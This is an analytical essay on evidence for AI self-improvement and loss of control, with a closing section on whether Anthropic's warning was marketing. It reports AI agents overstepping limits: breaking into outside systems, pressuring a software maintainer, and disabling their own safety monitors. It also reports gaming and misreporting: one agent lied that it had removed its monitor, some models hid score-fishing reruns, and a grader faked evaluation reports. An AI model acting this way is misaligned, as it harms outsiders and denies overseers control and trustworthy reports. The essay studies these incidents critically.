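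METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but outsiders can't see how it weighed computing power against labor, so the finding doesn't settle for them whether faster coding leads to self-improvement.

Tom's Hardware lists reasons to expect the supply to grow slowly. Two makers of the memory that AI chips need had sold out for the year, large electrical transformers took three to five years to arrive, and new grid connections took three to seven. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data centers due to open in 2026 would be late or canceled. These shortages limit how many chips companies can add, but Davidson is concerned with an AI system finding better uses for the chips a company already has, which the shortages don't prevent.

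Even if the improvements don't compound, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that pace.

### The time-horizon trend

In June, the main public evidence for continued improvement was METR's time horizons. One objection is that they require only a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an engineer. METR also publishes time horizons at an 80% success rate, which are always much shorter and, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

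Requiring 80% success instead of 50% affects when models can do a task more than it affects the trend. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and both double every four months, models will reach any given task length at 80% about nine months after they reach it at 50%. Favaro and Clark could therefore fairly say that the trend looks the same, but "reliably" was still the wrong word for the 50% figure.

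The objection is stronger against recursive self-improvement than against faster coding. An engineer can throw away a failed attempt and ask again, but a system working alone needs many steps to go right. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the system gets through ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per step it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. The ability to check work matters as much as the ability to do it, because a system could improve on these odds by catching its own mistakes.

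In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's trend in November using longer and harder tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than Favaro and Clark had reported. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, which is more than three working days. The June forecast that models would manage tasks of several days during 2026 has therefore come true for tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate.

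The length of the time horizons is less certain than the trend. Later that month, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

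### When agents write the whole paper

Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to what the skeptics had in mind. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

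An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs and the open web. One author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on a scale of 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' early hypotheses resembled the original authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

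The agents' response to criticism looked least like good research. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred answers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting explosive AI progress, which could have influenced the study's design. However, the AI reviewers also rejected the papers, and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures.

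The standard was also very high, since the original authors had worked on their questions for months. Favaro and Clark had predicted that AI would handle tasks that take days in 2026 and weeks in 2027, so failing at a months-long project in the summer of 2026 doesn't contradict their forecast. It does show that the gap they admitted to was wide. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended in this way and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving known scores, the incremental path that Favaro and Clark describe could produce a lot of progress without agents that can write a good paper.

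### Rediscovering a training method

In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as useful as one that people had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the human paper, and neither had internet access.

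On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them. This is bad for supervised research, because someone has to check every result. It would be worse in a loop without people, because the next model might build on an improvement that was only luck.

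The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already worked, and many human projects produce nothing as good. A fairer baseline would be several researchers who start from the same point with the same budget, including those who fail.

The models also struggled to carry out an idea they already had access to, which is a different problem from the missing ideas that Newport and Marcus stress. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, appeared to have memorized the human paper, but neither fully matched its result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These results also complicate the finding by Kirgis and colleagues that agents could do all the engineering, because an agent may be able to get every experiment to run and still not get a new method to work.

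### Choosing experiments

The best evidence for Favaro and Clark's view that taste can improve comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a paper by two researchers at P-Zero Research. *TasteVal* separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight research tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end GPU.

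Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

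Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Better taste matters for the dispute about computing power because a lab that needs half as many experiments to learn the same thing has, in effect, twice as many chips for experiments. Epoch AI's argument is strongest if each advance takes a fixed amount of computing power, but better taste would reduce that amount. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improvements in taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that results from one GPU carry over to the huge clusters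 that AI companies use.

There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over fully to real research. The tasks gave quick, clear scores, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, was doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models were quickly getting better at reaching expert results with less computing time, but were improving more slowly at surpassing those results.

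Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, into four classes ranging from tuning an existing recipe to inventing a component that didn't exist in the literature. None of the models' submissions counted as inventions, and neither did any of the human experts'. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The test isn't strong support for Marcus and Newport, because it is better evidence of what people try when they have 40 hours of GPU time and a score to raise than of whether models can invent.

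Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The community behind Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is strong evidence that a model can contribute new ideas to a problem that people had failed to solve since 1859. It doesn't show that models can choose which problems are worth solving, or that they would do as well in AI research, where no proof checker can confirm that an idea is right.

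### Tasks that need judgment

TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, which is part of research taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn assigned every model its problem. METR's November update included some less structured tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization, and were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

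Models remained weak on some of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They can show the same weakness in routine office work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

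The failure to design useful tests is probably the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. A company that trains a new model has to check whether it is better than the old one, and existing tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. A model that built its own successor would have to write new tests to tell whether the successor was an improvement.

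## Evidence that models escape human control

The skeptics' case is strongest against the part of the June paper that made the news, its warning about loss of control. In its only sentence on how this might happen, the paper suggests that today's "rare" misalignment could compound from one model to the next. Anthropic gave no data for this and described no case in which anyone had lost control of a model. Favaro and Clark added that people might never manage to build the tools needed to tell "which trendline we are actually on".

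Testing the claim means finding out how often models exceed their instructions, whether their developers notice, whether the developers can then stop them, and whether any of this gets worse from one model to the next. By December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on the first three questions but not on the fourth, which the warning depends on most.

Anthropic had already published some of the evidence by 4 June. METR began *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the main public catalogue of such evidence, for its Frontier Risk Report. By mid-June the catalogue listed 44 cases in which an AI agent had clearly acted against its user's intention. Twenty-one came from recent Anthropic system cards, 13 of them from the card for Mythos Preview. Favaro and Clark cited none of them, although the cases were the best available evidence that today's models are sometimes misaligned.

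### How often models overstep

"Rare" was a fair description of misbehavior in everyday use. Before June, OpenAI had one of its models review tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents, according to AINews. The most common kinds of misbehavior, such as getting around restrictions or deceiving the user, each affected less than 1% of the traffic, and OpenAI saw no scheming or sabotage in real use. But 1% of ten million sessions is 100,000, so even a rate below 1% can mean that misbehavior happens every day.

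*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on difficult hacking tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of runs. The institute called these figures a lower bound. Anthropic found a much lower rate of break-ins to real organizations' systems. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had done this, or about one in 23,500.

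These rates differ more than a thousandfold, mainly because they measure different behaviors, and cheating on a test is much more common than attacking a stranger's computer. The rate also depends on the safeguards around the model, so a single figure for how often a model misbehaves wouldn't mean much. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

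### What happened and when it came out

The best-known incidents became public between July and October, but many of them had happened earlier.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents enter outside systems, including Hugging Face's | 12 May (first unauthorized message) to 19 July | Partly in late May, fully on 19 and 20 July | 21 July |
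| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April | 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | January to 6 October, mostly May and June | Often months later | By 16 October |
| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | The second on 6 October | 20 October |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first incident. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages on 12 May, and one of them reached the internet on 26 May, nine days before the June paper. An internal team saw some of this at the time, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't understand its significance. They had the affected service rebuilt, and by 8 July agents were online and exchanging messages again. Over the next few days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face,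 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wire stories on 5 June had wrongly reported that Anthropic said current models were showing signs they could escape human control. The claim itself was closer to the truth than the writers could have known.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude had reached the real internet during tests run with an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

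Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). The AI Security Institute then disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. An agent running on Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and Scientific American reported that the institute had not anticipated anything so severe. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

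On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of such behavior and its rules for disclosing it in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the total had reached 19. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

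The two October cases happened during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

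### Whether the companies withheld evidence

For Anthropic, these dates suggest ignorance more than concealment. Its earliest incident took place in April, so it already had the logs when Favaro and Clark published their warning, but nobody had read them. Birhane had suggested in June that Anthropic either lacked evidence or wasn't sharing it, but here it had evidence and didn't know. That clears Anthropic of hiding these incidents, though it is embarrassing for a company that was warning about losing track of what AI systems do.

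In mid-October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. In one of these, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered this in September. Most of the delay in adding that case came from OpenAI not noticing the spending, but some came after it knew.

The charge of withholding fits one episode much better. On 4 September, a group of outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed this publicly. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says the company had kept quiet for weeks. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI then said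 it was "past time" to define when it shares such incidents. OpenAI released its framework within two weeks.

OpenAI published the October cases within about two and a half weeks. This may not reflect progress, because incidents that take months to discover can't yet appear among the recent ones, so the average delay will always look shorter for the latest cases. The concentration of cases in May and June is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI was training the models behind the Hugging Face incident then and later searched that period closely.

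All these counts depend on what companies look for and choose to report. METR warns in its catalogue that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to disclose.

### Early signs of what the paper feared

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". A safety researcher quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) thought the details pointed to potentially deeper problems, perhaps at other companies too. Some of OpenAI's agents had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, so a hacking assignment can't explain all of the behavior.

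The incident also suggests how misalignment could grow, which Favaro and Clark had not explained. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems they were supposed to leave alone and sent one another unauthorized messages, and that the training reinforced the probing. More generally, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wrote in a September essay that Forlini quotes, when an automated scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes the model more likely to cheat again.

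Scoring programs are often AI models themselves. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some responses correct and didn't consistently flag the behavior. In another of OpenAI's published cases, from 6 October, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. If faulty graders help to train the next model, they could plausibly pass the fault on to it. That is close to what Favaro and Clark feared, and it could happen while people are still choosing the goals.

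A plausible route is much weaker evidence than a measured trend. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in July that recent models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models". Anthropic's three incidents weakly suggest the opposite. Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. The newest, an internal test model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic calls this pattern a reason for cautious optimism but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

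METR's catalogue can't show whether newer models misbehave more than older ones. It has 13 cases from the system card for Mythos Preview and only one from the card for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may have looked harder for misbehavior in Mythos Preview or written up more of what it found. More capable models also get harder tasks and more access, which gives them more opportunities to misbehave. A fair comparison would require testing old and new models on the same tasks with the same safeguards.

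Even that would not test whether faults compound. Researchers would have to let a model with a known fault help train and grade its successor, then check whether the fault grew over several generations. Anthropic's August study, in which Claude agents trained bad behavior out of other models, shows that AI involvement can also reduce misalignment, but it covered only one round of training toward a goal people had set.

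The measurements may also become harder to make. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that short tests can miss behavior that appears only over long tasks, and that future models may learn to leave things out of their written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic learned much of what they know about these incidents by reading the models' written reasoning.

### The dispute over "going rogue"

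News stories used "going rogue" for nearly all of this. Veiga defined the term for the Associated Press as meaning that an AI "has taken action beyond the task it was asked to perform". That would include a coding agent that cleans up the wrong folder, while many readers probably imagine something closer to a machine that nobody can switch off.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Seth as saying that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed connects this with Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering". Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, used it before the incidents to describe how designers, deployers and customers can each blame somebody else. Birhane similarly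 complained that Anthropic was passing responsibility to its neural network.

Others took up the argument in September. Higgins (2026) wrote in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word “rogue” lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa's main example comes from late April, before the June paper. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem at PocketOS, a small software company, and deleted the storage that held its live database. The agent could do this because a file it could read contained a credential that allowed the deletion.

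Seth's description fits much of what happened at Anthropic. The company told Claude to break into a target, wrongly told it that everything was simulated, and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation also suits Anthropic, because a network setting is easier to fix than a model.

But it leaves out some details from Anthropic's own report. Opus 4.7's reasoning correctly identified the system as real in all four of its runs, and none of the runs stopped for that reason. Mythos 5's reasoning noted that its planned attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Without being told to argue past that objection, it then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

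The description fits OpenAI's agents less well. OpenAI had not given many of them internet access or permission to communicate, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Scientific American that the agents should have known better, because breaking into an outside firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Higgins argues that OpenAI's agents don't appear to have been restricted from breaking into outside databases. In the hospital data case, though, the website itself had first refused the agent's request.

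People at OpenAI still made the incident possible by running the tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring that covered most internal coding agents. OpenAI thinks that monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The tasks also contributed. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI said it had added, should be standard.

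The two readings conflict less than the argument about words suggests. OpenAI is responsible for the engineering failures that let its agents get out, but it still matters that the agents kept looking for a way out. Training probably caused that behavior, and OpenAI is responsible for the training too.

Many who reject the word "rogue" still worry about the systems. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but reports that researchers are increasingly concerned. Furze writes in *Rogue AI* (2026) that none of the cases is a rogue AI and "that is exactly why it should worry you".

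### Overstepping and loss of control

When an agent exceeds its task, someone can usually fix the problem. Loss of control also requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control, and none of the disclosed incidents meets that condition. Once OpenAI understood what was happening in July, it began stopping the test runs, locked away the weights of the main model involved (the stored numbers that make up the model), and paused part of its training.

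METR grades each case in its catalogue by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest level covers staying within the task, the middle levels include evading routine security or monitoring, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. In June METR judged that surviving a determined shutdown effort was well beyond the abilities it had observed in agents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written before the summer's incidents, had likewise found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

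Detection is weaker than the ability to shut models down, which is of little use until someone notices a problem. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for 68 days before an alert on 19 July led to a full investigation. The company's first fix failed within days because the people making it didn't understand the problem.

The October cases matter beyond their immediate effects because OpenAI found agents weakening monitors. In June, METR had reported that none of its 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing the evidence. By the autumn, the AI Security Institute had also reported that agents in its test wiped evidence of what they had done. People caught these agents too, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't class the October cases among its most severe.

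According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, where the agents were too determined to finish the job, but says it has no satisfying explanation. The security team loses its alerts whatever the cause. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

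OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants serious cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, but both measures depend on the monitor still running.

### Skepticism after the incidents

The incidents changed what some people in the industry said. Just before the June paper, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger run.

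Skeptical writers continued to object to the larger story that AI could destroy humanity. In September, MacInnes argued in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that if AI did kill off humanity, the people "promoting, developing and imposing" it would be to blame. In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* still called the idea a story imposed by the industry. Both views are compatible with the incidents having happened, because MacInnes is assigning blame and a break-in during a test is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction.

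In October, one of OpenAI's coding agents removed its monitor during a routine job and gave the programmer a false account of what it had done. Marcus had written in June that the faster coding Anthropic had shown was "entirely under human control", which may have been true of the examples in the paper but doesn't describe this incident.

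## The charge that the warning was marketing

On 1 June 2026, three days before it published the June paper, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO) to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. In May, it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company, at about $965 billion. Nolan reported on 5 June that some observers wondered whether the warning was partly meant to stir up excitement before the IPO.

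The talk of a pause looked odder still because in February Anthropic had dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. It had promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. In June, Favaro and Clark gave much the same reason for not pausing alone, so the argument predates their paper, but Anthropic had already used it to get out of a promise.

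Critics who say the warning was marketing make at least four different accusations: that Anthropic wanted to raise its share price, to win rules that hold back rivals, to take credit for favoring a pause it doesn't want, or to please opposing audiences without committing to anything. Some of these accusations are much more convincing than others.

### Raising the share price

A warning that Claude might build its own successor also implies that Claude is extraordinarily capable, which is what investors want to hear. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* calls the paper potentially scary "because it's also great marketing". Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, suggests that such warnings may also help with hiring, because many of the best engineers come from a Silicon Valley culture that shares these fears. They may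 appeal to customers too. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", and that the company courts businesses by stressing safety.

The dates support this accusation less than they first appear to. The $965 billion valuation came before the paper, so the paper can't have caused it. Axios had also reported on 7 May, more than three weeks before the filing, that Anthropic was claiming "early signs" of AI building itself, which makes it less likely that the filing prompted the warning. But companies usually plan an IPO for months, so Anthropic may already have had one in mind in May.

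Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. They closed the first day at $97.17, up 17%. Nobody can say how much of that price, if any, was due to a paper published more than five months earlier.

Some of the paper's contents would also have raised the price of Anthropic's shares, while others would have lowered it. Investors would like to hear that engineers are merging eight times as much code, but an investor who thought Anthropic might soon pause development would presumably pay less. The paper would work best as a sales pitch if investors believed the figures and ignored the talk of a pause.

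Calling a product dangerous can also attract unwanted government attention. About a week after the paper, the Trump administration put Anthropic's newest models on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access to them temporarily. Newport thinks one could read this as the government partly "calling foul" on Anthropic. In April the company had said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, and in June it released a version with guardrails that, as far as Newport could tell, it could have added in April.

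### Winning rules that hold back rivals

David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it uses fear to get rules that suit an established company and burden its challengers. Anthropic rejects this description. The Washington Examiner's July opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) makes the same charge in its headline, that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

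According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework for Congress would require independent testing only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The requirement would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both amounts would be exempt however large its model. The rules would cover Anthropic and its biggest rivals, so the proposal looks like a poor way to keep small challengers out.

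Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, makes a better argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and says that Anthropic consistently supports regulation that gives it an advantage. It wants the government to require tests and audits it already does, so the new rules would cost it less than they cost its competitors.

This is probably true, but a sincere company would do the same. If Anthropic thinks a practice makes AI safer, it has reason to adopt it and to want others to do so. A more telling test is whether Anthropic supports any rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) offers a possible example, proposing legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The company closest to automating its research would lose the most from such a limit, and that could well be Anthropic.

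Sacks later made a different complaint, that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", comparing AI regulation to the slow bureaucracy of the office where Americans get driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Slow approval would also delay Anthropic's own models, so Sacks's complaint is more an objection to regulation in general than evidence that Anthropic is trying to trap its rivals.

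### Asking for a pause it doesn't want

Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the paper was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". He also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. In remarks quoted by Outlook Business, Marcus said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and called this an incredible, "cost-free piece of rhetoric".

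The two criticisms are stronger together. If a company is sure that others won't pause, it gives up nothing by offering to pause if they all do. Anthropic did little to counter this impression, and it didn't answer Scientific American's questions about how a slowdown would work.

Others took the offer more seriously. Lawfare described it as a market leader publicly saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably did the same. That is a little stronger than what Anthropic wrote, since Anthropic only forecast what it would do. Lawfare also pointed out that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist quoted by Outlook Business, thought the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, because Google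 DeepMind and OpenAI were also moving toward stricter review of models.

Marcus turned out to be largely right about the pause. In November Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

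Giansiracusa's phrase "full speed ahead" less accurately describes what Amodei has argued since September, when Amodei began calling for slower development. But by METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were by then improving about twice as fast as before, so the phrase still describes the company's actions fairly well.

### Pleasing opposing audiences

ControlAI, which thinks the danger is real, accused Anthropic of satisfying both worried and enthusiastic audiences while committing to nothing. Sacks made a similar complaint from the opposite side. In a June post quoted by Outlook Business, he accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement and racing ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote.

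Anthropic told investors about AI's risks too, which is evidence against the charge that it told each audience only what that audience wanted to hear. Its founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and the accompanying document discussed threats to humanity. Someone can consistently think that a technology will cure diseases and that it might also kill people.

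ControlAI had a stronger case about commitments. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access, and people can at least see whether it keeps that commitment. But it made the commitment only in September, after the summer's incidents had put much more pressure on AI companies.

### Newport's dilemma

Newport's essay, which The New York Times published later in June, contains the most developed version of the marketing charge. He uses "doom trolling" for the way AI companies solemnly describe the harm their models will cause while acting helpless to prevent it. He argues that this is morally indefensible whatever the companies believe:

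- If they believe that their products could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they must stop work immediately and use all their resources to make other companies stop too.
- If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a small number of shareholders.

In *Dear AI Companies*, a shorter post on his website, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. That would be absurd mainly because Ford could end the danger by no longer selling the trucks. Anthropic couldn't end the danger from AI by closing, because OpenAI and Google would carry on developing it.

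Favaro and Clark's reason for not pausing alone is that less careful rivals would take the lead. If they are right, a company could believe its own warning and still have a moral reason to continue.

Whether they are right depends on facts that nobody has established. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic stays in the race and 12% if it leaves, because someone more reckless would then lead. Staying would be safer. But Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals hurry. If its departure would slow the race enough to cut the risk to 8%, then by the same reasoning it should leave. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, but he has an obvious interest in thinking so, and any other leading company could make the same claim.

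Newport rejects the reply on principle. He writes that the possibility of someone else doing something bad doesn't give you "the moral right to do something similar". His example is the American biotech industry of the 1990s, which lobbied Congress and international bodies for limits on human cloning rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. The principle is appealing, and many people would apply it to a company that sold weapons to a dictator on the grounds that a competitor otherwise would.

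The example is weaker because biotech companies could give up human cloning and still sell nearly everything they wanted to, whereas Anthropic's most dangerous research also improves its main product. Anthropic already does part of what Newport asks by lobbying for limits, but it has not stopped that research.

The dilemma also leaves out the many people who believe in a danger but care more about other things. Karpf thinks Amodei is one of them, and that his concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". This seems closer to the truth than either of Newport's options. It is still a serious criticism, because a company that puts its own business ahead of a risk to everyone deserves blame even if it is honest about the risk.

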